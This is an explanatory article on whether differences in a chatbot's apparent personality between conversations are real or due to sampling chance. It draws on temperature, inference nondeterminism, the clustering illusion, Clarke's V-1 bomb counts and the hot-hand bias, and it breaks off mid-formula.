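# Telling real differences between conversations from chance in a language model's apparent personality

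## What would it mean for one conversation to have its own character?

People who hold many conversations with the same large language model, through a service such as ChatGPT or Claude, often find that one conversation seems warm and another blunt or unusually playful. Some users come to treat such a conversation as an individual with a personality. Their reports are hard to judge because the models generate text partly at random, so some conversations would turn out warmer than others even if nothing set them apart beforehand.

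A user opens two chats with the same model on the same day. In the morning she asks for help with a cover letter and gets sympathy about how tiresome such letters are, a question about what draws her to the job, and an offer of a draft. In the afternoon she asks for help with another letter, in nearly the same words, and gets four bullet points. Each of these conversations, together with everything in its context (the text that the model takes as input), is an *instance* of the model, and each message the model produces in it is a *reply*. The user thinks she has met two characters. She may be right, or the two replies may come from opposite ends of one character's ordinary range.

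### How a reply comes about

A model produces a reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In an example from slides on Sebastian Raschka's site (2026), software turns the phrase "The capital of Germany is" into five numbers, one for each token. From these the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software then draws one token at random using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. In 10,000 draws, "Berlin" would come up most of the time.

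Often several next words are likely. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence beginning "The weather today was cold and". "Overcast" and "grey" are both likely to come next, and a random number settles which one appears. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" fits, so chance plays no part. (The watermark replaces the usual random number generator with a secret key combined with the preceding few words, which had no effect on the text's content or readability in Anthropic's tests.) Tone probably depends heavily on choices like the one between "overcast" and "grey". For example, a reply about cover letters can be correct whether it opens with sympathy or with a bullet point.

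A setting called temperature controls how much room chance gets. If the model gives token *i* a score z_i, its probability at temperature T is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose that three opening words have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 these become about 78, 20 and 2%, and at 2 about 47, 33 and 19%. Low temperatures favour the front-runner and high ones give outsiders a chance. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* puts the default in most applications at about 0.7, while Anthropic's documentation for developers gives a default of 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some newer models take the dial away: according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, a developer who tries to set the temperature of Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026, can get an error message.

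Temperature might shift the average tone as well as the spread around it. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, gave a standard personality questionnaire to six small models at temperatures between 0 and 2. Higher temperatures went with higher scores for extraversion (a correlation of 0.50) and lower scores for neuroticism (−0.59). But they gave each model the questionnaire only once at each temperature, and they concede that a model might have answered differently if asked again, so this is weak evidence for a shift in character.

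Whatever the temperature, each token drawn becomes part of the input for every later draw. If the morning reply happens to begin with "Oh", the model computes the rest of that reply, and every later reply, from text that includes it. Each token therefore depends on chance in its own draw and in all the draws before it.

### Why output varies even at temperature zero

A model often gives different answers to the same question even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token and so should produce the same answer every time. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct completions, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd,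 where the text reaches Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. A change in how busy the server is can therefore shift the tokens' scores very slightly. This rarely matters, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores higher. Users can't predict the load on the server, so these changes are effectively random to them.

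Thinking Machines Lab checked this explanation by replacing the routines involved with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 completions then came out identical, but a test workload on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some tuning. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the number and version of the graphics chips also change responses, and that in models that reason at length before answering, small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of thought.

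Rounding doesn't give a server a personality. It isn't known to make answers warmer, and at the temperatures usual in chat, the random choice of tokens presumably affects answers more than rounding does. *Sampling noise* in the strict sense is the variation that comes only from this random choice, with the model and input held fixed. Variation from rounding has a different source, but a user in a chat window can't tell the two apart. Because of rounding, even a researcher who sets the temperature to zero can't assume that two differing answers had different inputs.

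### What two conversations share and what may differ

Two instances of the same model normally run on the same weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. A chat in the morning does not change those weights. If another instance behaves differently that afternoon, the cause must be the random draws that select its tokens, the text it received, or the settings and machinery behind the chat window. A *systematic cause* is any difference between conversations in the text, settings or machinery that exists before the model draws its first token.

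Some of the text is invisible to the user. Every conversation in the Claude apps starts with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from Anthropic. For current models, Anthropic's *System prompts* gives only one version, which applies to some of the chats that run without web search. Anthropic does not publish the versions for all other chats, such as those that can search the web. So the user's two chats may have begun with different instructions because she had switched on web search in one of them. Anthropic also revises the prompt from time to time and has said that it includes the current date, so the text changes at least slightly each day.

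Other text comes from the user's own account. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, and that it selects what seems relevant to each reply. This material changes as the user keeps chatting, so a morning chat about a bad interview could affect an afternoon chat about a letter. A list of sources may appear under a reply, but OpenAI warns that it may not show every factor that shaped the answer.

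Some settings are designed to change the model's manner. OpenAI offers ChatGPT users a choice of personalities, including Friendly, Candid, Efficient and Cynical, and shows how each might answer the same message. In one example, someone whose text has gone unanswered for an hour asks whether they are overthinking it. The Efficient reply begins, "You are assuming intent from silence." The Friendly reply begins, "Probably. But that’s not a moral failing". Few pairs of chats would differ this plainly by chance. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes further controls for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji. A new personality applies immediately to every chat, including old ones, but a change in custom instructions applies only to future conversations, so two chats open side by side can run under different instructions.

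The model may differ between conversations. On March 16, 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.3 Instant, without renaming it, to improve its "follow-up tone" and cut teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe". ChatGPT may switch to another model when a user reaches a limit on the slower, more thorough Thinking levels, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. The chosen level of reasoning can also differ between chats. Some switches happen mid-conversation. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced on Simon Willison's blog (2025) that OpenAI had begun testing a system that sends individual sensitive or emotional messages to a different model. Such a switch happens after the conversation's first token, so it fits the definition of a systematic cause only loosely, but both it and a fault in the service come from outside the random draw.

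The last item on the list is the user. People's style changes between morning and afternoon, and they seldom notice. A good model ought to answer "Could you help me with this letter? I'm dreading it" differently from "cover letter, marketing job, 200 words."

A post on John D. Cook's blog (2026) shows how this looks to a user. Its author got a different kind of response from ChatGPT and could not tell whether the wording of the prompt, the custom instructions or the conversation history had made the difference. According to the post, many of these factors are beyond the user's control or too much trouble to vary one by one.

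### Character as a distribution

We need a definition of "curt" that allows for variation in behaviour before we can ask whether the afternoon instance is curt. Psychologists faced the same problem with people. Someone who talks all evening at a party may sit silently through a seminar the next day, and researchers argued for decades over whether traits such as extraversion exist if behaviour changes so much.

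The psychologist William Fleeson proposed that a trait is a distribution of behaviour. To measure it, people carry a device for a few weeks and record several times a day, on a scale from 1 to 7, how talkative, kind or organised they are being, which gives each person a distribution of scores for each trait. Fleeson's *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (2001) reported three such studies. The typical person regularly showed nearly all levels of all the traits, yet the centre of each person's distribution hardly moved. His later summary, *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004), reported that one person's behaviour varied more from occasion to occasion than people's averages varied from one another. Behaviour in one situation correlated with behaviour in another at no more than about 0.3 to 0.4, but people's averages in one week correlated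 with their averages in another at about 0.9.

A person's behaviour can vary widely from moment to moment while their weekly averages stay similar. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (2026) cites findings that only 18 to 33% of the variance in momentary behaviour lies between people. If the share is 25%, two moments from the same person correlate at only 0.25, so you can tell little about a person from a single moment. But if each person reports five times a day for a week, the expected correlation between two weekly averages is 35 × 0.25 / (1 + 34 × 0.25), or about 0.92, because the momentary ups and downs cancel out in the average. This formula makes the simplifying assumption that the moments scatter independently around each person's own centre.

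The same definition works for a conversation. An instance has a warm character if its replies *tend* to be warmer than other instances' replies to the same messages. One sympathetic opening isn't enough to show this, just as one talkative evening isn't enough to show that someone is an extravert. Variability is also part of character. Fleeson found that people differ reliably in how much their behavior varies, and one instance could likewise vary more than another with the same average warmth.

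A researcher can sample a model's distribution of replies directly, which is impossible with a person. She can save a conversation at a certain point, send the same next message fifty times from there, and score the replies for warmth. Then she can do the same with a second conversation. If the averages differ by more than chance allows, and keep differing across a range of messages, the two instances differ in character at that point. People are known to differ from one another to some degree, but two instances with the same weights and the same input may not differ at all, so the first step is to rule that out.

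### Three explanations of a perceived difference

Three explanations could account for the user's warm morning chat and curt afternoon chat. The difference may be *fresh noise*, meaning that each reply is a new draw from the same distribution and the morning's draws happened to be warmer. It may be an *early turn that persists*, meaning that chance set the tone of the first reply and later replies followed it because it was in their context. This effect of earlier replies on later ones is called *carryover*. Or the difference may come from a systematic cause that was there from the start, such as a different system prompt.

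A difference between conversations can arise by chance and still be real if it starts early and persists. Suppose a model opens warmly in half of all *runs*, or fresh executions, of a certain prompt, and each later reply matches the tone of the first nine times out of ten. The morning chat opens warmly and the afternoon chat curtly. Over the next twenty replies, the morning instance will be warm about eighteen times and the afternoon instance about twice. That is a large and lasting difference in character by Fleeson's standard, and the user would be right to expect it to continue. But nothing distinguished the two chats before the model sampled its first reply, and if she had started the afternoon chat again, it would have had an even chance of turning out warm.

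For comparison, imagine a model under fresh noise that is warm in half of its replies whatever came before, and one whose warm setting makes nine replies in ten warm:

| Explanation | Chance that the next reply is warm, after a warm opening | Chance that a fresh run opens warmly |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise | 50% | 50% |
| Early turn that persists | 90% | 50% |
| Systematic cause (warm setting) | 90% | 90% |

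Continuing the conversation shows whether the warmth lasts, and starting again under the same conditions shows whether it was bound to appear. Both tests are needed, because a user who only continues will mistake warmth that began by chance for warmth with a built-in cause. A user who only starts again may dismiss the warmth as noise even though it would have lasted.

The numbers in the example are invented, and how far real models carry an early tone forward has to be measured. But the mechanism is real. In the Feynman experiment, eight completions said "New York City", and the model generated every later word in those eight from a text that contained the phrase. This shows that a small chance difference can stay in the context. It doesn't show a difference in temperament, because a model could word a birthplace differently and keep exactly the same manner.

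In actual chats the explanations also mix. A system prompt may raise the chance of a friendly opening from 50 to 70%, and carryover may then keep later replies friendly. A user who gets a curt first reply is likely to write a shorter second message, which gives the model two terse texts to continue from instead of one. Starting again may not give a clean comparison either. If memory is on, the new chat may draw on the old one, and a user who opens a third conversation to see which of the two characters comes back has already changed the conditions.

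## How different do identical conversations look by chance alone?

Random variation between replies can make identical instances look surprisingly different. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being warm in each reply, regardless of what came before, and a user has two conversations of 20 replies each. In 27% of such pairs, the number of warm replies will differ by four or more, as with 12 and 8. If she has ten such conversations, the warmest will have about seven more warm replies than the least warm, on average. She might well call the warmest instance friendly and the least warm one cold, even though the model drew every reply from the same distribution.

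Short conversations are even more lopsided. In a chat of five replies from this model, at least four will share a tone 37.5% of the time (12 of the 32 possible sequences), which would make the chat seem to have a character. In a chat of 20 replies, the same proportion, at least 16, will share a tone only 1.2% of the time.

### Why people underrate chance

The *clustering illusion* is the tendency to see a cause behind the clumps that naturally occur in random data. It probably arises largely because people mistakenly expect even a handful of observations to mirror the process that produced them. In 1971 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this mistake *belief in the law of small numbers*. The name plays on the law of large numbers, the theorem that averages over many observations settle near the true value, because no such theorem holds for small samples.

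Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017) measured the mistake with coin flips in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*. They generated a million sets of flips, asked people how often various results occurred, and paid them for accuracy. On average, participants gave the first flip a 44 to 50% chance of being heads, but gave a flip that followed nine heads only a 32 to 37% chance. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a tail is "due". Apparently fewer than half of the participants held it, but it was far more common than the opposite belief.

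Someone who expects chance to even things out will find a streak suspicious. After a run of heads, she may still trust that the coin is fair and bet on tails. But she doesn't know how often a chatbot is normally curt, so after several curt chats it's natural to conclude that something has made it curt.

Answers in the experiments also depended heavily on how the question divided up the outcomes. In the first experiment, participants put the chance of exactly five heads in ten flips at 20% when they had eleven categories to fill in and at 39% when they had two (the true figure is about 25%). Once Benjamin and colleagues allowed for this, participants' beliefs about the number of heads in ten flips were roughly right. With a thousand flips, people made a different error. They gave 487 heads or fewer a 26% chance, when the true figure is 21.5%, because they did not realise how closely large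 samples stick to the average. A user who makes both errors will read too much into a streak of five chats and underestimate how much a log of a thousand replies can show.

### Flying bombs on London

The best-known example of the clustering illusion comes from the Second World War. In 1944 and 1945 Germany fired thousands of V-1 flying bombs, which were pilotless aircraft, at London, and people often said that the bombs fell in clusters. Clarke (1946), an actuary at the Prudential Assurance Company, tested this in *An Application of the Poisson Distribution*. He divided 144 square kilometres of south London into 576 equal squares and counted the bombs in each.

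There were 537 bombs, so the average was m = 537/576, or 0.932 per square. If each bomb is equally likely to hit any square, wherever the others fell, the number of squares with k bombs should be close to the Poisson formula:

576 × e^(−m) × m^k / k!

For k = 0 this gives 576 × 0.394, or about 227 squares with no bombs. Multiplying that by m gives the expected number with one bomb, multiplying the result by m/2 gives the number with two, and so on.

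| Bombs in the square | Squares observed | Squares expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 229 | 226.7 |
| One | 211 | 211.4 |
| Two | 93 | 98.5 |
| Three | 35 | 30.6 |
| Four | 7 | 7.1 |
| Five or more | 1 | 1.6 |

The total of 537 implies that the one square in the last row took seven bombs. People living there had reason to feel targeted, while 229 squares were not hit at all. But real clustering would have produced more empty squares and more heavily hit ones than the formula predicts, with fewer in between. Clarke compared the two columns with a chi-squared test, which adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over the rows. The sum was 1.17, and chance alone would give a sum at least that large 88% of the time. The mathematician William Feller included the table in his probability textbook and commented that "to the untrained eye randomness appears as regularity or tendency to cluster".

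Later work supports the count but limits what can be concluded from it. Shaw and Shaw (2019), in *The flying bomb and the actuary*, rebuilt the count from the London County Council's bomb damage maps. Clarke had not given the exact position of his grid, so they chose a rectangle of the same area that contained 532 V-1s, and again found a close fit (a p-value of 0.99). They also counted the bombs in 1,000 circles placed at random across the whole county, and repeating this with new circles gave p-values from very small to quite large. This is a poor test because the circles overlap, which counts many bombs more than once.

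Across London, the bombs did cluster. In *The V1 (Flying Bomb) attack on London (1944–1945)*, Evans and Delaney mapped all 2,420 that hit the London region. The density fell with distance from Tower Bridge, the presumed aiming point, and chance could hardly explain the pattern (p = 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹). In the inner boroughs, the density was 3.8 bombs per square kilometre south of the Thames and 2.4 north of it. Clarke's result is consistent with this because he had deliberately picked an area where the average density was nearly constant.

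Clarke's method could also have missed a fair amount of real variation. If half the squares in a grid of 576 had the northern density and half had the southern, the unevenness would raise the variance of the counts by only about 4%, while chance alone typically moves it by about 6%. A table like Clarke's would probably still show a good fit. Comparing the halves directly would probably reveal the difference, because the expected totals would be about 173 bombs in one and 274 in the other, a gap nearly five times its standard deviation. Feller took Clarke's table to indicate "perfect randomness and homogeneity of the area", which is more than a good fit can establish.

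The same can happen with chats. A user's conversations may look random when she counts them all together, even if web search makes some of them a little curter. She is much more likely to find the difference if she sorts them by whether search was on.

### Streaks across twenty conversations

A user has conversations one after another, so she sees a cluster as a streak. If each of 20 conversations is equally likely to be warm or curt, independent of the rest, the chance that a particular five in a row are all alike is only 1 in 16, since the last four must match the first. But a streak of five can start at any of 16 places, so it would not be surprising to see one somewhere in the 20.

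To get the exact probability, count the sequences that contain no such streak. Any sequence divides into blocks of identical conversations: warm, warm, curt, warm has blocks of two, one and one. A sequence has no streak of five if every block has a length of four or less. Let B(n) be the number of ways to divide n conversations into such blocks. The last block has a length of one, two, three or four, so

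B(n) = B(n−1) + B(n−2) + B(n−3) + B(n−4)

where B(0) = 1 and B is 0 for negative numbers. Starting from n = 1, the values are 1, 2, 4, 8, 15, 29 and so on, up to B(20) = 283,953. The first block can be warm or curt, and after that the tones must alternate, so twice as many sequences, 567,906, have no streak of five. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences in all. That leaves 46% with at least one streak of five.

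If blocks are limited to three instead of four, the calculation shows that 77% of sequences contain a streak of four or more. Streaks of at least six occur in 24% of sequences, and streaks of at least eight in 5%. If the user would notice only curt streaks, the chance of five in a row is 25%.

The gambler's fallacy makes these streaks seem rarer than they are. Suppose a user thinks each chat has only a 40% chance of matching the one before, roughly the chance that Benjamin and colleagues' participants gave to another head after five heads in a row. She would then estimate the probability of a streak of five at 24%, about half the true figure.

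Researchers also draw conclusions from streaks. *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) describes experiments on whether GPT-4o rates Vladimir Putin more highly after writing a favourable essay about him. One "personality" seemed to appear for a few days before another took over, so the researchers guessed that OpenAI was trying out different versions on different accounts. They may be right, but chance can also produce a few days of similar results, and they would need other evidence to tell which explanation is correct.

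### Who notices and who posts

So far there has been one user. Now suppose that a certain quirk, such as ending a chat with a limerick, turns up at random in 1% of all conversations, and that a million people have 20 conversations each. The chance that a given person sees it k times is

C(20, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(20−k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k conversations out of 20. About 818,000 people never see a limerick, 165,000 see one and 16,000 see two. Roughly 1,000 see three or more. For each of those thousand the quirk is striking, since it has appeared in at least 15% of her chats and none of her friends has seen anything like it. She may well post about it. The 818,000 have nothing to post. A reader of the forum could therefore find hundreds of honest reports of a model that has taken to limericks, all of them produced by chance.

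People give extra weight to what happens near them even when they know better. *A Sort of Inverse Square Law* (Shaw, 2019) describes a V-1 that killed 121 people when it hit the Guards' Chapel in June 1944, close to the office of R. V. Jones, the Air Ministry's head of scientific intelligence. Jones later said that this bomb affected the government more than it should have, because "the ones that get near you really bring it home".

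Selective posting may also have skewed a blind test. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, a user built a website where people could compare answers from the two models without knowing which was which. According to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs. GPT-4o*, a slight majority of those who posted their results had preferred GPT-5. Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings and training data, got the opposite result when it paid 490 people to compare the models blind in 850 conversations. They preferred GPT-4o 48% of the time and GPT-5 43% of the time. The two results could differ because of who chose to post, because the prompts were different, or by chance. If Surge AI's raters had no preference, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in eight, though the company called its result a clear preference.

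Users also choose what to notice, usually after seeing the chats. A user who notices bluntness has seldom decided beforehand to watch for it, and she might equally have noticed jokes, apologies, bullet points or flattery. Suppose there are 30 such traits, each present in half of all chats and independent of the others. In 20 chats, the probability of a streak of eight chats in a row that are alike is about 5% for any one trait, but 81% for at least one of the 30. Real traits overlap (a model that jokes more may also use fewer bullet points), so the true figure would be lower, but a user who hasn't decided what to look for will still usually find a streak in something. Statistical corrections exist, but they require a list of the traits she could have noticed, which few users will have.

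The two kinds of selection multiply. With 100 independent quirks as rare as the limerick, about 96,000 of every million users will see at least one of them three or more times.

### Can readers tell one character from two?

The obvious experiment is to show people pairs of transcripts, some from the same model and settings and some from different models or settings, and ask them to judge by personality which pairs are which. This would measure how often readers see two personalities where there is only one. No one seems to have published such an experiment, and similar studies mostly test something else. For example, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found in *Can Humans Tell?* that 1,054 people couldn't reliably distinguish news written by language models from news written by humans.

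There is better evidence that people often notice real differences when a prompt gives a chatbot a distinct *persona*, or character to play. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), 193 people each talked to one of eight versions of a chatbot that asked for donations to a wildlife charity, then tried to identify its attitude, authority and style of reasoning. They recognised the attitude with high accuracy in every version, but authority and reasoning style less well in some. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), users chose a chatbot's traits. Most felt the change, and one said that more "decency" took the bot from "borderline rude" to "respectful". But these users knew what they had asked for, so some may have perceived a change because they expected one.

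People can miss subtler differences. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), participants discussed their opinions with either a standard chatbot or a personalised one and couldn't tell which they had. Their average ratings of how much it flattered or agreed with them were almost the same, 4.6 and 4.4 on a nine-point scale. Researchers may still find differences that participants miss by counting words and turns in the conversation logs. In *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking*, Abukar, Zhai, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 people three versions of GPT-4.1 under the neutral names Titan, Europa and Neptune. Titan, which had instructions to be sociable and energetic, wrote the longest messages. Conversations with the methodical Europa had more turns, and users wrote a larger share of the words.

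Chat windows make the judgement harder because they normally show one reply at a time. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, had 19 people each read a single answer from GPT-4 and, separately, sets of ten answers to the same question. One question was a logic puzzle about which of three women has an elder brother. In one set of ten, three answers correctly named Clarissa and most of the others named Keira. Someone who saw only one of the ten might have thought the model careful or careless, depending on which answer they got. Seeing ten answers did not significantly change how much people trusted the model or how human it seemed, but with 19 participants the study could have detected only a large effect. One participant took the differences between answers as a sign that the model knew a lot.

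### When the pattern is real

Users are sometimes right when they complain that a model has changed. Surge AI's raters may not have had a real overall preference, but they marked GPT-4o as too flattering in 9% of conversations and GPT-5 in 2%, a difference far too large to be due to chance. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured 40 personality traits across successive models from three companies. On average, the largest difference between any two of the last three ChatGPT versions was 0.26 on its scale, compared with 0.13 for both Gemini and Claude. This fits users' reports that ChatGPT's personality had changed noticeably.

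Users can also notice a real change but misidentify it. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in early 2026, thousands of people protested that the newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (*Empathy Is Not What Changed*, 2026) ran the same scripted conversations on three OpenAI models and had another model score the replies. Empathy scores did not differ significantly, but the newer models were better at spotting a crisis and more willing to give advice best left to professionals. All three models averaged almost 9 out of 10 for empathy, which left little room to detect a loss of warmth, so users may have been responding to something the scale missed.

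A report can have a systematic cause even if chance could produce one like it, so that possibility alone is not a reason to dismiss it. In the limerick example, suppose that 1,000 of the million users have a forgotten instruction in their settings that raises the rate from 1% to 50%. Almost all of them will see three or more limericks, but so will about 1,000 others by luck. The instruction would therefore be the cause for about half of the people who could post such a report.

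The number of limericks a user reports can then separate the two groups. Nearly all of the lucky thousand will have seen exactly three, and the expected number who see six or more is well below one in a million. Of the users with the instruction, 98% will see at least six. A user who counted ten limericks in 20 chats is therefore almost certainly not experiencing the clustering illusion, provided that she counted every chat and not just the ones she remembers.

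## Does a streak of similar replies show that a character has taken hold?

When a long chat starts curtly and then turns warm for six replies in a row, the streak alone is weak evidence that the instance has settled into a character, because chance produces streaks within a conversation just as it does across conversations. A better question is whether a warm reply makes the next one more likely to be warm. Basketball researchers have argued over a similar question since 1985: whether a player who has just made several shots has a *hot hand* and is more likely to make the next one. Fans believe so, but for three decades most psychologists and economists thought they were wrong, largely because of a statistical mistake that anyone counting what follows a warm reply could also make.

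### The Cornell experiment

In "The Hot Hand in Basketball" (1985), the psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky found no hot hand in professional games. But defenders guard a player more closely after he has scored a few times, which could cancel out a real hot hand. So the researchers also ran an experiment without defenders, which Miller and Sanjurjo describe and reanalyse in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (2018).

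Twenty-six players from Cornell University's men's and women's teams took part, and all but three took 100 shots. They shot from a distance at which they would make about half, changed position after every shot and had money at stake. Players' success rates averaged 49% after at least three hits in a row and 45% after at least three misses in a row. Chance would often produce a gap of that size (p = 0.49), and the researchers concluded that belief in the hot hand was "a powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion".

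They assumed that a player with no hot hand, whose chance of a hit never changes, would show a gap of zero on average. Miller and Sanjurjo proved that the expected gap is negative.

### Why a fair coin seems to avoid repeats

Suppose you flip a fair coin three times and, after each head, write down the next result. You would expect half of the results on your list to be heads, on average. There are eight equally likely sequences:

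| Sequence | Results written down | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

Two of the sequences leave the list empty. The average share in the other six is (0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1/2 + 1) / 6 = 5/12, or about 42%.

The coin is still fair. Four of the eight results in the table that follow a head are heads. The bias comes from calculating a separate share for each sequence and then averaging the shares with equal weight. HHH contributes two heads, but its share counts no more than that of THT, which contributes one tail. The 1985 analysis also calculated a percentage for each player and averaged the percentages.

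A player who makes 10 of 20 shots in a random order will, on average, appear to shoot better after a miss than after a hit. For any given hit, only nine of the other 19 shots are hits, so the next shot is a hit 9/19 of the time on average, or 47%. For any given miss, all ten hits are among the other 19 shots, so the rate is 10/19, or 53%.

Longer streaks make the bias worse because they overlap. If a player has hit three in a row and hits the fourth, the fifth shot also follows three hits and is counted too. If he misses the fourth, none of the next three shots can be counted. A counted hit therefore tends to be averaged with later shots, while a counted miss may be one of very few and weigh heavily in that player's percentage. Simonsohn (2020), in *The Hot-Hand Artifact for Dummies & Behavioral Scientists*, describes this as a biased search that stops at a miss and continues after a hit.

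The bias can be large even in sequences that look long. Ritzwoller and Romano (2021), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, repeatedly simulated 100 flips of a fair coin and compared the share of heads after a streak of heads with the share after a streak of tails. On average, the share after a streak of heads was lower by 1 percentage point for streaks of one, 3 for streaks of two, 8 for streaks of three and 18 for streaks of four. With 40 flips, it is lower by about 20 points for streaks of three, according to Miller and Sanjurjo.

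### The corrected result

The Cornell players had an average gap of +3 points where a player with a constant 50% chance would have averaged about −8. Miller and Sanjurjo corrected each player's figure according to the number of shots taken and the overall success rate, and the average rose to +13 points, with a standard error of 4.7. In the 2015–16 season, the best three-point shooter in the NBA was 12 points better than the median one. After the correction, 19 of the 25 players with a measurable gap did better after hits than after misses, compared with 15 in the raw figures. (The other player never took a shot after three hits in a row.)

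The correction had an even bigger effect on a replication in which Olympic players took only 40 shots each, raising the average gap from −2 points to about +18. In three other shooting studies, the corrected gaps were between 4 and 8 points. Miller and Sanjurjo consider all these figures conservative. Three hits in a row are only a rough sign that a player is hot, so the shots they counted as "hot" probably included many by players who were just lucky.

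### One streaky player in 26

Ritzwoller and Romano reanalyzed the Cornell data with a *permutation test*. They shuffled a player's hits and misses many times and calculated the gap for each order. The p-value is the proportion of shuffled orders whose gap is at least as large as the real one. This test needs no correction for bias, because the shuffled orders have the same number of hits as the real one and the same bias. They also proved that only tests of this kind have exactly the intended false-alarm rate whatever the player's underlying success rate.

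For all 26 players together, the p-value was 0.004 with streaks of three and 0.04 with streaks of two, but 0.15 when they looked only at the previous shot. They then tested each player separately, with a stricter threshold to allow for 26 chances of a false alarm. Only "Shooter 109" stood out consistently. He missed his first nine shots, soon after made 16 out of 17, then missed 15 out of 18, and then made 16 in a row. Fewer than one shuffle in a thousand gave a gap as large as his. Without him, only one of the eight combined tests they tried was still significant at the 5% level.

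This doesn't show that the other 25 had no hot hand, because the experiment had too little *power*, the probability that a test will detect a real effect. Ritzwoller and Romano considered a case in which half of all players are streaky, and a streaky player's success rate rises from 50% to 53.8% after three hits and falls to 46.2% after three misses. They think real players are unlikely to be streakier than this, judging by how much success rates vary across the NBA. By their formula, the Cornell experiment had only about a 24% chance of detecting even that much streakiness. The largest of the four shooting experiments they examined, with 8,400 shots, had little better than an even chance. The evidence is too weak to establish whether the typical hot hand is large or negligible.

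Miller and Sanjurjo have since acknowledged part of this problem. In *A Cold Shower for the Hot Hand Fallacy* (2024), they write that the reversal of the 1985 result relied largely on a single statistic and on data too weak for testing individual players. Their broader analysis covers four controlled experiments, one with sessions six months apart, and they present the results as robust evidence for the hot hand.

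### Do people overestimate a real effect?

A hot hand can exist and still be much smaller than fans think. The 1985 researchers asked 100 fans about an imaginary player who makes half his shots. On average, the fans expected him to make 61% after a hit and 42% after a miss. They also expected a player who makes 70% of his free throws to make 74% of his second throws after making the first and 66% after missing it, a gap of 8 points. Based on later studies with far more data, Simonsohn puts the true gap for free throws at 0 to 2 points. Players took these throws in pairs, so no streaks overlap and the bias doesn't arise.

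Simonsohn also points to bets that the Cornell players placed on their own shots. Making a shot had a correlation of 0.40 with betting on the next one, but only 0.05 with making it. To see how streaky a player would have to be for successive shots to have a correlation of 0.40, he simulated an unrealistically streaky one, who shoots like the NBA's least accurate player after a miss and like its most accurate after three hits. Even this player's successive shots had a correlation of only 0.17.

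Miller and Sanjurjo replied that we can learn very little from bets about the probabilities people have in mind. A player whose estimate rises from 49.9% to 50.1% after a hit might switch every bet from "miss" to "hit". Some evidence also suggests that players can recognise a hot hand. When Miller and Sanjurjo pooled the Cornell bets, they found that players' hit rate was about 7 percentage points higher when the bettor had predicted a hit. In another experiment, semi-professionals ranked their teammates by how much each improves after three hits in a row, without having seen the shots taken in the experiment. Their rankings matched the results fairly well (a correlation of about 0.6).

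*Explaining to Gilovich about the hot hand* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, sides with the 1985 researchers on this question, accepting that fans greatly exaggerate the effect and that people see a hot hand even in random sequences. Ritzwoller and Romano consider the matter unsettled because nobody has measured belief and performance on the same scale. They suggest asking an observer, before each shot, for the probability that it will go in, and paying more for better predictions. The same design would work with chatbots if users estimated how likely the next reply is to be warm. It would show whether people who sense a character taking hold are imagining it, exaggerating it or judging it correctly.

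### The bias in a conversation of twenty replies

To apply all this to a chat, treat the conversation as the player, each reply as a shot, and a trait such as warmth as a hit. Suppose that a conversation has n replies and that each one is warm with probability p, whatever came before. The appendix to Miller and Sanjurjo gives a formula for the expected share of warm replies among those that follow a warm reply:

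E = [p − (1 − (1−p)^n) / n] × [n / (n−1)] / [1 − (1−p)^(n−1)]

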